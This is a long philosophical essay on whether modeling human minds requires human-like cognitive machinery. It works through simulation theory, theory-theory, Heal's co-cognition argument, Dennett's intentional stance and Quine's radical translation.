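# Whether modeling human minds requires human-like cognitive machinery

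## Two accounts of how people understand each other, and the question they raise

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "mindreading" to mean working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, or will do as a result. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Someone who knows that Steve wants a banana, and that Steve believes the grocery store still has some, can predict that he is going there when he leaves the house. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how people do this. According to simulation theory, people understand others mainly by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. According to theory-theory, they apply a body of knowledge, often unconscious, about how minds work.

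The argument is about human psychology, but it also bears on what kind of thing could understand people at all. A system with a very different make-up from ours could model people well if knowledge can be enough, but not if the only method that works is running a similar mind.

### One chess move, two explanations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know what her opponent will play next. On the simulation account, she imagines herself in his place and pretends to have his goals and beliefs. He wants to win, thinks his attack is strong, and has not noticed that her bishop threatens his rook. She applies her own decision-making mechanism to these pretend states and runs it "off-line", so that it produces a decision without her making the move. She then attributes that decision to him. She needs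 no general information about how chess players decide, because she uses her own ability to choose chess moves.

On the theory-theory account, she does have such information, and she reasons from it. Theory-theorists propose principles such as that a person who directs his eyes at an object in good conditions will normally see it, and that a person who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will normally decide on that action. She infers her opponent's move from such principles and what she knows of him. She may be unable to state the principles. Theory-theorists say she knows them tacitly, as a native speaker knows grammar.

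Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, use "theory" broadly for any internally stored body of information (or misinformation) about psychological processes. It need not contain anything like a scientific law, and it could be stored as a list of sentences or in a connectionist network, a web of simple linked units. On that usage, a computer network that had learned information about people from examples would also have a theory of them.

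The chess case is more complicated than either account suggests. The principle that people do what they think will get them what they want doesn't settle which move the opponent thinks will win. To work that out, the player presumably looks at the board and asks herself what seems best. Stich and Nichols, who lean towards theory-theory, readily accept that people do this sort of thing. They discuss the psychologist Paul Harris's example of predicting which sentences other English speakers will judge grammatical. The obvious method is to read each sentence, notice whether it sounds right, and assume that others will agree. It would be strange to suppose that the person predicting keeps a second copy of English grammar for other people. Stich and Nichols are happy to call this method a kind of simulation, but they dispute that simulation explains the later step, from knowing someone's beliefs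 and desires to predicting what the person will do.

Simulation theorists count David Hume and Adam Smith, who wrote about sympathy, as forerunners. The modern version of their theory dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper defending it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* traces theory-theory to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that people understand mental life through a folk theory absorbed from their culture rather than by looking inward. Theory-theorists have since disagreed about where this knowledge comes from. Some think children build it much as scientists build theories, by revising it when predictions fail, while others think it matures in an innate module of the mind.

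Both accounts can explain how children respond to a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Asked where Maxi will look, five-year-olds point to the box, and children of three to four point to the cupboard. A simulation theorist can say that the younger children cannot yet pretend to be someone who knows less than they do, while a theory-theorist can say that they do not yet have a theory that allows for false beliefs. Davies (1994) reviewed this test and several follow-up experiments in *The Mental Simulation Debate* and found nothing decisive either way. Many theorists now hold hybrid views, on which people both simulate others and apply a theory.

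### When a simulation needs no theory

In a 1989 paper that Davies quotes, Alvin Goldman, another early defender of simulation theory, explained when the method should work. A simulation can be accurate without any theory behind it if the process driving it and the simulator's starting states are each the same as the target's, or relevantly similar. The simulator will then end up in a final state that matches the target's, even if she has no idea what the process is or how it works. Goldman calls such a simulation process-driven, whereas a theory-driven prediction relies on information about the process.

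The chess player can fail on either condition. If she forgets that her opponent has thirty seconds on his clock, she starts from the wrong states. If her opponent is a chess engine that searches millions of positions, she can start from the right states and still predict the wrong move, because she doesn't think the way the engine computes.

On Daniel Dennett's own account of mindreading, the intentional stance, people predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought the idea of simulation rested on a confusion. In 1987 he asked his readers to imagine being a suspension bridge and to wonder what they would do when the wind blew. What they imagine will depend on what they know about physics. Someone who believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant, and that prediction will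 be only as accurate as the belief. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. If it is no different, then people who "simulate" others are using a theory to predict them.

Heal and Goldman replied that someone can imagine having a friend's beliefs and let her own mind run, because it works much like the friend's. She has no bridge-like process to run when she imagines being a bridge, so she must rely entirely on what she knows about bridges. This seems right as far as it goes. Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that the simulator must at least assume that other people resemble her, and that this assumption is itself a small piece of theory. But a process can depend on a fact without anyone knowing the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pinch of salt, which dissolves because of its molecular structure without needing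 to know chemistry.

Jackson's point does have some force when people differ. Gordon says a simulator has to adjust for relevant differences, and it is hard to see how she could do that well without information about them. Someone who finds candidate A the obvious choice may remember enough odd remarks from an acquaintance to predict that he will vote for candidate B. She might make the adjustment as an actor does, by getting into the part, but she still has to notice that an adjustment is needed.

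In reply to Dennett, Heal and Goldman also concede that a system needs a theory to guide it when it tries to simulate something radically unlike itself. The question about very different systems starts from this concession. A machine unlike a human being would be in roughly the same position toward people as people are toward bridges. It would be an outside predictor, meaning a person, formula or machine that predicts someone without sharing the mental machinery that produces the behavior, so it would have to rely on information.

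Theory can predict some things without simulating them. Engineers use it to predict how bridges will behave far better than anyone could by imagining being a bridge. Stich and Nichols give a similar example about aircraft. To find out how an airplane will behave in certain weather, one can build a model and test it, or work the answer out from the plane's specifications and aerodynamic theory. The calculation doesn't need to resemble the plane, but it does require a good theory of aerodynamics, and it is much less clear whether there could be an equally good theory of human thought. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, suspects that no theory humans could know would give specific predictions of what people will think, partly because it is so hard to say in general what is relevant to what.

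Even if people understand each other by simulating, it doesn't follow that simulating is the only way to do it. Much of the philosophical literature is about how people do it. In *Replication and Functionalism* (1986, reprinted in Heal 2003), Heal argues against the idea that ordinary people view one another as they view stars or clouds, as complex objects with hidden insides about which they form hypotheses. One can agree with her and still think that something other than a person could understand people that way. In her 1994 paper, Heal treats it as a further question whether anyone does, or ever will, think about others' thoughts in a different way.

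### Reuse and resemblance

So far "simulation" has meant running a process like the other person's. Philosophers have tried to define it more precisely, but one obvious definition does not distinguish the two accounts.

On the obvious definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in significant respects and has the function of doing so. Goldman added the condition about function because resemblance runs both ways, so without it, seeing a banana would count as simulating someone else's picturing one. Susan Hurley argued in 2008 that this definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an example in which Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. A friend pictures a yellow banana using the visual system with which he normally sees. Rosanna the Super-Reasoner pictures one too, but she produces her image from detailed knowledge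 of how vision works, using an extraordinarily powerful reasoning mechanism. Both images resemble what Lisa sees, so both count as simulations by the resemblance test, even though Rosanna has done exactly what theory-theorists say people do.

Hurley instead defines simulation as reuse. One state simulates another if it comes from the same type of mechanism, used for something other than its primary job. The friend reuses his visual system to picture the banana, so he, unlike Rosanna, simulates Lisa's experience.

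Goldman was not persuaded that reuse is enough for simulation. Someone could reuse his visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, and nobody would call that a simulation of what Lisa sees. The sensible response is to require both reuse and resemblance, as several philosophers do. Resemblance concerns whether the simulator got the right answer, and reuse concerns how she got it. Since a good theory and a good simulation should both give right answers, only reuse distinguishes them. Rosanna could match Lisa's experience perfectly and still be an outside predictor, so accuracy alone can't show that a predictor works the way people do.

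Heal raised a difficulty against her own side that applies even to reuse. Suppose a woman could unhook her heart, feed it pretend inputs such as three flights of stairs, and read off how fast other people's hearts would beat after the same climb. This would work only if her heart were relevantly like theirs. Heal argues that a heart carries as much information about hearts as anything could, and that the woman would count as having a tacit theory of hearts, at least on the definition of tacit knowledge that Davies favors. On that definition, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, something inside her plays the causal role that the principle plays in the reasoning. The size and muscle tone of the woman's heart play those roles.

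Heal concludes that the debate should not be about hidden mechanisms, and prefers to ask whether the ability to think about someone's thoughts can be separated from the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. One could also conclude that if a similar mechanism is useful because of the information in it, it is at least possible for something that isn't a heart or a mind to contain the same information. That doesn't show that anyone could collect the information or write it down.

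In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, Stich and Nichols repeat their 1997 verdict that "simulation" covers so many different things that it "picks out no natural or theoretically interesting category", and report that Heal largely agrees. They are probably right that asking which side wins is unhelpful. Both halves of the claim that modeling a mind takes human-like machinery are ambiguous, so it helps more to split the claim up.

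### What "human-like machinery" and "modeling a mind" could mean

Cognitive scientists often follow David Marr in separating the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical structure that carries out the procedure. A human brain and a computer, for instance, can both work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. So "human-like machinery" could mean the same biological mechanism, down to the kind of tissue. Some philosophers have held that each type of mental state is identical with a type of neural state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism notes that this view seems to entail that creatures with brains unlike ours could not share our beliefs and desires. Even if that is true, it concerns having a belief, and someone could represent another's belief correctly without having it.

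On a weaker reading, the predictor must run the same kind of process, whatever the predictor is made of. Goldman's conditions require only a relevantly similar process and don't mention neurons. Heal imagined people with two separate decision mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real decisions and one for imagined ones. She thought the imagined decisions should still count as simulations, but Hurley's definition excludes them because it requires the same type of mechanism. If Heal is right, a machine that reasoned as people do could simulate them in the full sense, and simulation theory gives no reason to rule out machines as such.

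On the weakest reading, human-like machinery only has to represent situations the way people do. Two chess players may calculate differently but both see a position as one where the king is exposed. They would group the same positions together and have similar expectations about them. A program might share those groupings but choose its moves by a procedure no person could follow. Another might sort positions by features no human player has ever noticed and still predict human moves.

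"Modeling a mind" is just as vague. In its weakest sense, it means predicting behavior, which a person can often do without thinking about minds. If the opponent has given the same reply to an opening in forty games, the player can expect it again in the forty-first. Goldman accepts that people often rely entirely on learned regularities like this.

Attributing mental states is different from predicting behavior. Stich and Nichols describe Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just learned that Maria is Italian. Most people conclude at once that Sven will think Maria likes pasta. They have attributed a belief to him without predicting anything he will do. Conversely, a system could predict a chess opponent's moves very well without representing that he has not seen a bishop.

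Modeling a mind might instead mean working out what someone would value if he thought it over. The opponent might, for example, prefer losing a beautiful game to winning because the other player's clock ran out. He may never have faced that choice, and what he does in a tournament may be a poor guide to what he would prefer on reflection, so even a complete record of his moves might not contain the answer.

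"Modeling human minds" and "human-like cognitive machinery" each have three readings, which makes nine possible claims, and evidence for or against one may not bear on the others. A formula that forecast people's choices from a few numbers would be strong evidence against the claim that predicting behavior takes a human kind of process, but it would provide very little evidence about whether a machine could work out what people would value on reflection. The later sections therefore address particular pairs of readings. Heal's argument about relevance, which comes next, is mostly about whether attributing thoughts takes the same kind of process. She holds that to follow where someone's thinking will lead, one has to think the matter through oneself.

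## The argument that only a similar mind could keep up with human thought

Suppose Ruth lives on an island and learns on Friday morning that the ferry isn't running. Her brother's wedding is on the mainland on Saturday. A friend who wants to predict what Ruth will conclude has to consider what else she knows. Ruth may know that a neighbor has a boat, that the forecast is bad, or that the ferry was running again by noon the last time this happened. She may remember that her brother, who worries about the weather, once talked about postponing the wedding. Any of these could change what she expects or does next, and nobody could have specified beforehand that her brother's worrying would be relevant to a ferry cancellation.

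Heal's case for co-cognition, her name for thinking about the same subject matter as the person whose thoughts one wants to follow, starts from this feature of ordinary thinking. Heal developed it from *Replication and Functionalism* onward, and one can set it out in steps:

1. What a person will conclude from a belief depends on which of her other beliefs are relevant to it.
2. Almost any belief might turn out to be relevant to any other.
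3. So no finite theory, or at least none that people could know, lists in advance what is relevant to what.
4. People nevertheless follow one another's thinking fairly well.
5. So they must do it by thinking about the subject itself and relying on their own sense of what matters.

In her 1994 paper, Heal concedes to theory-theorists that people may know, as a piece of theory, that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, and that they may need general notions such as belief and perception before they can think about another mind. But she denies that people know from any theory what Ruth's particular beliefs will lead to, given her particular desires. To work that out, in her view, the friend has to entertain the same thoughts and work through how they connect.

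### Relevance and the frame problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. A robot that carries a cup from the table to the sink needs to know what its action changes and what it leaves alone. The coffee in the cup moves too, but the walls stay the same color and the price of bread doesn't change. A programmer can't list everything that stays the same, because the list has no end, and a robot that checked every item before acting would never act. The robot has to go straight to the few facts that matter, and a rule for picking them out is very hard to state.

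Theory-theorists run into the problem whenever they put "normally" or "other things being equal" into a principle. Someone who wants to reach the mainland and believes that her neighbor's boat will get her there will normally ask for the boat, but she may not if she owes the neighbor money. A complete theory would have to explain what "normally" covers. Heal points out how much theory-theorists are assuming here, namely that the problem has a finite solution people can grasp, and that every child has already absorbed it in some stronger sense than being able to think sensibly about what matters.

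This is a good reason to doubt that people carry such a theory in their heads, but it isn't a proof. Even if almost anything might be relevant, a finite theory could still cope, just as a finite grammar covers endlessly many sentences. Brains are finite too, and they do find what is relevant, so the most Heal can claim is that no human being could know a theory that does the same. She words the claim that way herself, writing of a "humanly knowable" theory, and says she won't try to establish it in that paper.

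Heal also has some sympathy for the more ambitious thesis that no future science could remove the need to simulate, because she thinks that what a thought represents makes it the thought it is. A science that described thoughts without regard to their subject matter would therefore miss what explains their effects. This thesis would rule out much more than a theory in the head, but Heal says she has not done enough to make it plausible.

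### Why store a theory of reasoning?

Simulation theorists also argue that using one's own mind to model others takes less work than building a theory of how minds work. Ruth's friend can already think about ferries, boats and weddings, because he needs to in his own life. It would be odd for his brain to build, store and consult a separate account of how reasoning works when it could just reason. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why any system should build a general model of systems like itself if it could use itself as a stand-in.

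Gordon compares the method to video compression. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so compression saves space by treating each frame as a copy of the last one and recording only the differences. He thinks the brain similarly assumes that the facts are the same for everyone and makes an effort only for the exceptions. If a woman on a path steps to one side, an observer explains this by the puddle in front of her, without thinking about her beliefs. The observer would consider her beliefs only if something didn't fit, for instance if there were no puddle.

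Gordon applies the same reasoning to inverse planning, which means inferring goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have led a planner to the observed actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described this as inverting a theory of rational action. They acknowledged that observers might instead invert their own planning process, and Gordon takes them to concede that this would fit their data just as well. He asks why the brain would then need a model of planning at all. As further evidence, he cites studies in which watching someone else's movement interferes with one's own, especially when the movement is toward a visible goal. That suggests watching and moving compete for the same resources, though following a movement is quite different from following a train of thought about a wedding.

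Simulation takes mental resources too. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, point out that a person who simulates in imagination needs something to generate pretend beliefs and desires, a decision-making system that works more or less normally on them, and a way to take the resulting decision off-line so that she doesn't act on it. Until we know much more about the brain, it is hard to say which method takes fewer resources.

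The economy argument is much weaker when the predictor isn't human. The saving Gordon describes is available only to something that already has a mind like the target's. A machine without one might need a lot of resources to learn how people think, but it could still succeed. And if the ability being reused is just the ability to reason about ferries and boats, any system with that ability gets much of the same saving.

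### Abilities and machinery

Gordon's argument is about how brains work, and evidence could count for or against it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Goldman and Hurley also treat simulation as a straightforward question for cognitive science, but Heal does not. In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, an essay from 1998, Heal (2003) separates two ideas that others had treated as one. The first is that people predict others by running their own decision-making mechanisms on pretend inputs, a hypothesis that only evidence could settle. The second is that being able to think about someone's thoughts involves being able to think about what those thoughts are about. This is a claim about the abilities of whole persons, and Heal holds that it is a priori, so that one can see it by reflecting on those abilities.

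In her 1994 paper, Heal notes that riding a bicycle and extracting square roots are separate abilities, so a person can easily have one without the other. But nobody could entertain possibilities, such as wondering whether the ferry is running, without being able to make any judgments about what is actually so. Heal concludes that wondering is an extension of judging. She thinks the same is true of thinking about Ruth's thoughts, which takes the ability to think about ferries plus some extra sophistication.

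Heal grants that it could be awkward for the hypothesis about machinery if brain scans showed that hypothetical and ordinary reasoning use different areas. She doesn't think such scans could show that people have one theory about what is actual and another about what is possible, because she can make no sense of that idea. Stich and Nichols prefer questions that experiments can answer, and they suggest looking for patients who make very strange decisions themselves but predict other people's decisions normally. Such patients would be a problem for off-line simulation, which uses one mechanism for both deciding and predicting. They might not be a problem for Heal, as long as the patients could still think about whatever the other people were deciding.

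If people could be predicted only by running similar mechanisms off-line, a machine without such mechanisms could not predict them. But co-cognition, as Heal describes it, requires only that the predictor can think about the same subject matter, whatever it is made of and however it does its thinking.

### Jack and Pam

Heal claims that in "usual and central cases" co-cognition is necessary, meaning that people have to think about the subject matter of others' thoughts. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, Nichols and Stich object that this leaves open what "have to" means, how much one needs to know about the subject, and which cases count as usual. They test the thesis on the example of Jack, an atheist who knows next to nothing about Pam's exotic New Age religion.

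Jack learns that, according to Pam, something has prigilated Sam's karma to his nsisim. She also believes that Sam's kong has been debinating him from a hostile bekong, and that this bekong is trying to undermine Sam's Clear. Does Pam believe that Sam will lose his Clear? Jack has no idea, as Heal would expect. Then someone tells him four more of Pam's beliefs:

- Once something has prigilated a person's karma to his nsisim, he is no longer karmafied.
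- Kongs don't debinate people who aren't karmafied.
- In Sam's Klingon, only a person's own kong can debinate him.
- Unless something debinates a person, hostile bekongs succeed in whatever they are trying to do to him.

Jack can now infer that Sam is no longer karmafied, so his kong won't debinate him, and nothing else can. The bekong will therefore succeed, and Sam will lose his Clear. Jack predicts that Pam believes this, and he may well be right, although he couldn't say what a kong is. The sentences are nonsense to him, so he can't think the thoughts he attributes to her.

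How much this damages Heal's argument depends on how strictly one reads her. She illustrates separate subject matters with a country boy who knows a great deal about vegetables and almost nothing about stocks and shares. The example suggests she means that thinking about another person's thoughts requires more than a minimal grasp of what those thoughts are about. If so, Jack is a counterexample, because he knows no more about Pam's religion than the country boy knows about the stock market.

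Heal replied that Jack co-cognizes with Pam in a very thin sense, because he understands words like "unless" and "only" and so grasps the logical form of her thoughts. On this more lenient reading, any grasp of the subject is enough for co-cognition. Nichols and Stich answered with Cam, who is from another sect whose language has two connectives that Jack doesn't understand, "blip" and "blap". Sam tells Jack that anyone in the sect who has held a belief of the form "p blip q" for over three days, or who holds one at full moon, will end up believing "blap q". Cam has believed a sentence of the form "p blip q" for weeks. Jack can predict which "blap" sentence Cam will come to believe without understanding any of it, including the logical words.

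Heal might mean only that people typically co-cognize and could not manage without it. Nichols and Stich agree, and say that everyone else does too. They had already written that the obvious way to predict someone's answer to a sum is to do the sum oneself. On this reading, Heal's thesis is true, but it concerns only ordinary people and leaves open whether some other kind of predictor could succeed by another method.

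The two cases seem to show that prediction without co-cognition is possible in principle, but they do less to weaken the argument about relevance. Jack succeeds with Pam because someone has picked out the four beliefs that matter from the thousands she must hold, and picking them out is the hard part. Pam also believes that Sam's kong has been debinating him, while her other beliefs imply that it no longer would. She might conclude that the debinating has stopped or that this kong is making an exception. The logical form doesn't determine which, so Jack has to guess that she will conclude the first. He probably thinks of a guardian who stops protecting someone who has lost his standing, and if so he is doing a little co-cognition.

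With Cam, Jack gets a ready-made law about how the sect's members think. An outside predictor could certainly use such laws for ordinary human thought if they existed. But Heal claimed that there are none that people could know, and a law that Nichols and Stich invented for an imaginary sect is not evidence against that claim.

Nichols and Stich are more convincing about why co-cognition works. Heal explains it by saying that people are rational, at least in the minimal sense that their thoughts tend to follow the connections between things. Ruth's friend follows the same connections as Ruth and so reaches the same conclusion. Nichols and Stich point out that Pam can predict Sam's religious conclusions perfectly well when they share a religion that is entirely false. Their thoughts have no real connections to follow, but Pam makes the same connections as Sam. This amendment seems right, and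 it makes the task harder for an outside predictor, which has to reason well from what someone believes about the world and will go wrong if it reasons only from how the world is.

### Where reasoning gives out

Heal (2003), in *Simulation, Theory and Content*, first published in 1996, argues that simulation must be central in dealing with the contents of other people's mental states, meaning what they believe, want or fear, but is much less clearly relevant to anything else about them. In another essay, quoted by Stich and Nichols, she limits her claim to cases where one state with content leads to another and their contents are rationally or intelligibly linked. Ruth's step from "there is no ferry" to "I need a boat" is such a case. If a sedative has made Ruth stop caring about the wedding, her friend can't predict that by following her reasons.

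People need information to predict some changes in reasoning, such as the effects of a pint of whisky. Davies and Stone (1998), who give this example in *Folk Psychology and Mental Simulation*, treat those effects as a matter for empirical theory. One could also drink a pint and see what happens. Stich and Nichols mention the same method for psychoactive drugs and do not object to it, though they distinguish it from simulating in imagination. A system without a human body would have to rely on the theory alone.

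Heal uses "rational" broadly, to include shortcuts taken under pressure, analogies that strike people, and habits of thought that their communities encourage. Stich and Nichols object that the word then covers whatever people happen to predict well. In one experiment they cite, Loewenstein and Adler showed people a mug, asked them to imagine owning it, and had them name the lowest price at which they would sell it back. When the participants were then given the mug, they asked for more than they had predicted. Heal argues that the extra attachment isn't rational, since owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so simulation shouldn't be able to predict it.

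Stich and Nichols compare this with a question Kahneman and Tversky asked about two travelers who reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the people asked, 96 percent said the second traveler would be more upset. They are presumably right, although Stich and Nichols know of no test. The second traveler's reaction seems no more rational than the attachment to the mug, yet people predict his reaction but not the attachment. Stich and Nichols suggest dropping rationality from the account and treating it as an open empirical question which mental processes people can run on pretend inputs.

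The objection seems fair, because Heal has no independent way to say which steps are intelligible. The paper *Simulation and Irrationality* counts her restriction as an advantage, arguing that people understand deep irrationality differently from one another's everyday thinking. That may be true, but it doesn't help with the mug example.

Davies and Stone describe a case that doesn't involve reasoning but that simulation may still cover. Someone predicting what a climber will do imagines hanging from a rope over a cliff, with no foothold and slipping hands. This may frighten her enough to disturb her thinking much as real panic disturbs the climber's, so that she predicts what he will do without a theory of panic. They also discuss people who learn what most subjects did in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Such a person can correct her predictions and still be baffled by the subjects'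 behavior, and by her own if she would have done the same. A theory can apparently predict behavior correctly without making it intelligible.

### Whether the predictor has to be human-like

Heal's restriction weakens the case for needing a human kind of mind. When one thought leads to another for a reason, a predictor has to see the reason, but the argument about relevance doesn't imply that only human beings can see reasons. When whisky changes someone's thinking, Heal holds that people need a theory as well. A machine that could reason about the world, knew a great deal about it, and had good information about whisky's effects would seem to meet both requirements.

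People can even use their own minds to predict someone whose mind works differently. *How not to build a hybrid* (2010) argues that much of what philosophers call simulation is really fact-finding, in which a person uses her own reasoning or memory to learn about another person's mental states, just as she uses her eyes to find out what he can see. For example, Otto is a fictional amnesiac who writes everything he learns in a notebook. A woman who once learned the same fact as Otto can predict what he will say by recalling it herself, even though she knows that he will look it up. Her prediction is right because they learned the same fact, so it doesn't matter that he stores it in a notebook. The paper concedes that the mechanism would matter for explaining how Otto came by his answer.

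Something distinctively human could still matter for predicting Ruth, because her friend needs to know what will strike her as bearing on the ferry, not everything that does. A system much cleverer than Ruth might see at once that the tides make the neighbor's boat useless, and wrongly expect her to see it too. One that sorted the world into quite different categories might make connections that would never occur to her and miss the ones that would. Either could do worse than a fairly dull human friend unless it also knew a lot about what people notice. The friend can tell much of this without having to learn it, by noticing what strikes him.

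So general intelligence and knowledge of the world are probably not enough, and the predictor also needs to know, or share, people's sense of what matters. Heal gives some reason to think that nobody could write that sense down, but she doesn't show that a system couldn't learn it from examples. Her claim is only about theories that human beings could know. A large network, such as a language model trained on human writing, might hold a great deal of information about what people find relevant in a form that nobody could state. Heal could reply that anything able to cope with relevance is thinking about ferries, and so is co-cognizing. That would save her thesis, but it would no longer imply that the predictor must work the way people do. If she denied that the network was thinking about ferries, its success would count against her thesis.

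Heal's argument leaves open that behavior may not contain enough information for anyone to learn this, or that the learning may take too much computation. It also starts with a friend who already knows what Ruth believes and wants, and only has to predict what she will think next. In *Simulation, Theory and Content*, Heal sets aside the question of how anyone works out a person's thoughts and feelings from her surroundings and behavior, which she considers importantly different. A system that had nothing in common with Ruth would have to answer that question first.

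## Interpreting a mind from the outside

Philosophers have described several procedures for working out what a stranger believes and wants from her surroundings and behavior. Few of these procedures require the interpreter to have a particular kind of mind, but human habits of thought may still enter through the procedures' assumptions.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of nature, much as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. But one needs the physical stance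 to predict what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium.

The third way is the intentional stance. The main example in Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess computer too complex for even its designers to predict from its program. Its opponent does best to work out the strongest move in the position and expect the computer to play it. The steps are as follows:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
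2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Roughly, these are the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests.
3. Work out in the same way which desires it ought to have. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

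Someone who watched another person load a gun will have trouble convincing anyone that she didn't know it was loaded. But people don't notice everything around them. In a crowded room, hardly anyone works out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, because it doesn't matter to them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool may rightly believe that he is sitting a yard from the stool and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett also starts by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational, and lowers his estimate when the agent's behavior forces him to.

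Dennett's intentional stance rarely gives an exact prediction. In chess, he estimates, it usually rules out about nine in ten of the legal moves. It works better for coarser predictions. If a US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, anyone could predict that the president would confer with his cabinet and fire the secretary, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send in letters about the editorials. Dennett doubts that any practical extension of physics or biology could predict that chain of events.

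None of these steps depends on how the agent works inside. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) retells Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and a robot, Sally. Sally's program produces the same actions as Mary in any situation but computes them quite differently, so her pauses and slips may not match Mary's. Someone who attributes Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally will still predict Sally's actions just as well. The predictor could presumably work differently from both of them. But the second step assumes that the predictor can tell which truths are relevant to an agent's interests, and Heal thinks nobody could write down that ability as a theory.

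### The Martians and the stockbroker

Dennett holds that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety really does have beliefs. He doesn't count a lectern as a believer. We could correctly predict that it won't move by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit. With people, the stance often yields predictions that we have no other practical way to get.

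The trouble with this answer is that which predictions "we" could make in another way depends on how clever we are. An engineer can predict a thermostat without crediting it with beliefs about the temperature. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict us in the same way, without ever thinking of anyone as believing or wanting something. They are such good physicists that they can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. It seems to follow that we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs, so having beliefs is relative to the observer.

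Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. The market would have carried on in the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if someone else had placed it. Martians who don't see this are like someone who knows every detail of one spark plug but doesn't realize that a different one would run the engine just as well.

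Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She calls the caller "dear", repeats that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation that includes the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away and so avoiding a crash. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because she knew nothing about the intersection.

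I think one should be careful about how much this contest proves.

A Martian who could only calculate forward from particles would be just as amazed by someone who glances at a smooth slope and predicts that a rock will roll to the bottom. He lacks the habit of describing things coarsely, and talk of beliefs and desires is one coarse description among many. Dennett himself points out a further flaw, which is that a Martian who competes with a human being already treats her as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. He might fail to see that the rest of us are agents too, but he can't lack the idea of an agent, because beings who observe, theorize and communicate must think of themselves as agents.

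Dennett answers the charge of relativity by arguing that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this more precise. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can always be described by listing the dots one at a time. If most of them fall into alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, it is shorter to say so and list the exceptions. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if the data have some description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If there are so many exceptions that listing them saves nothing, no pattern remains.

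Daniel Dennett's most vivid example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, the cells could be arranged to form a computer that plays chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine that included such a computer would fill a screen about three kilometers wide, with cells a millimeter across. Someone could predict the whole game by applying the rule to every cell, without knowing that it was a game. But a person who recognized the chess could predict White's next move by working out the best one, and would be right most of the time with a tiny fraction of the work.

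In principle, an outside predictor could forecast everything people do without modeling their minds. But nobody could collect enough information or do the calculations, so any actual predictor needs the shorter description that modeling minds provides, and has to find it first. Dennett says that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that are invisible to us. Presumably they might also overlook patterns we find obvious, so a very different mind might not notice a pattern even if it is real.

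### Starting without a shared language

The human in the contest relied mostly on understanding English. W. V. Quine, in a 1960 book, considered a field linguist studying a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". She tries the word out when other rabbits appear, and people assent. But they would also assent if the word meant "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since those are present whenever a rabbit is. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but first she would have to decide which of their expressions means "the same", and the odd translations would still fit the answers if she translated that expression differently.

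Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers say and do and still disagree with each other, with no further fact to settle which is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* extends this conclusion to beliefs. In practice, a linguist translates a word as "rabbit" because a rabbit is what she would have remarked on herself. That is a sensible guess about other human beings, but a Martian linguist who naturally thought in terms of temporal stages of objects might find a different translation just as obvious.

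Donald Davidson called the wider problem radical interpretation, which is working out a speaker's beliefs and meanings without a shared language. Beliefs and meanings depend on each other. If a man says "Es regnet", an interpreter could tell what he believed if she knew what the words meant, or guess what the words meant if she knew what he believed, but at first she knows neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that she has to work out both at once.

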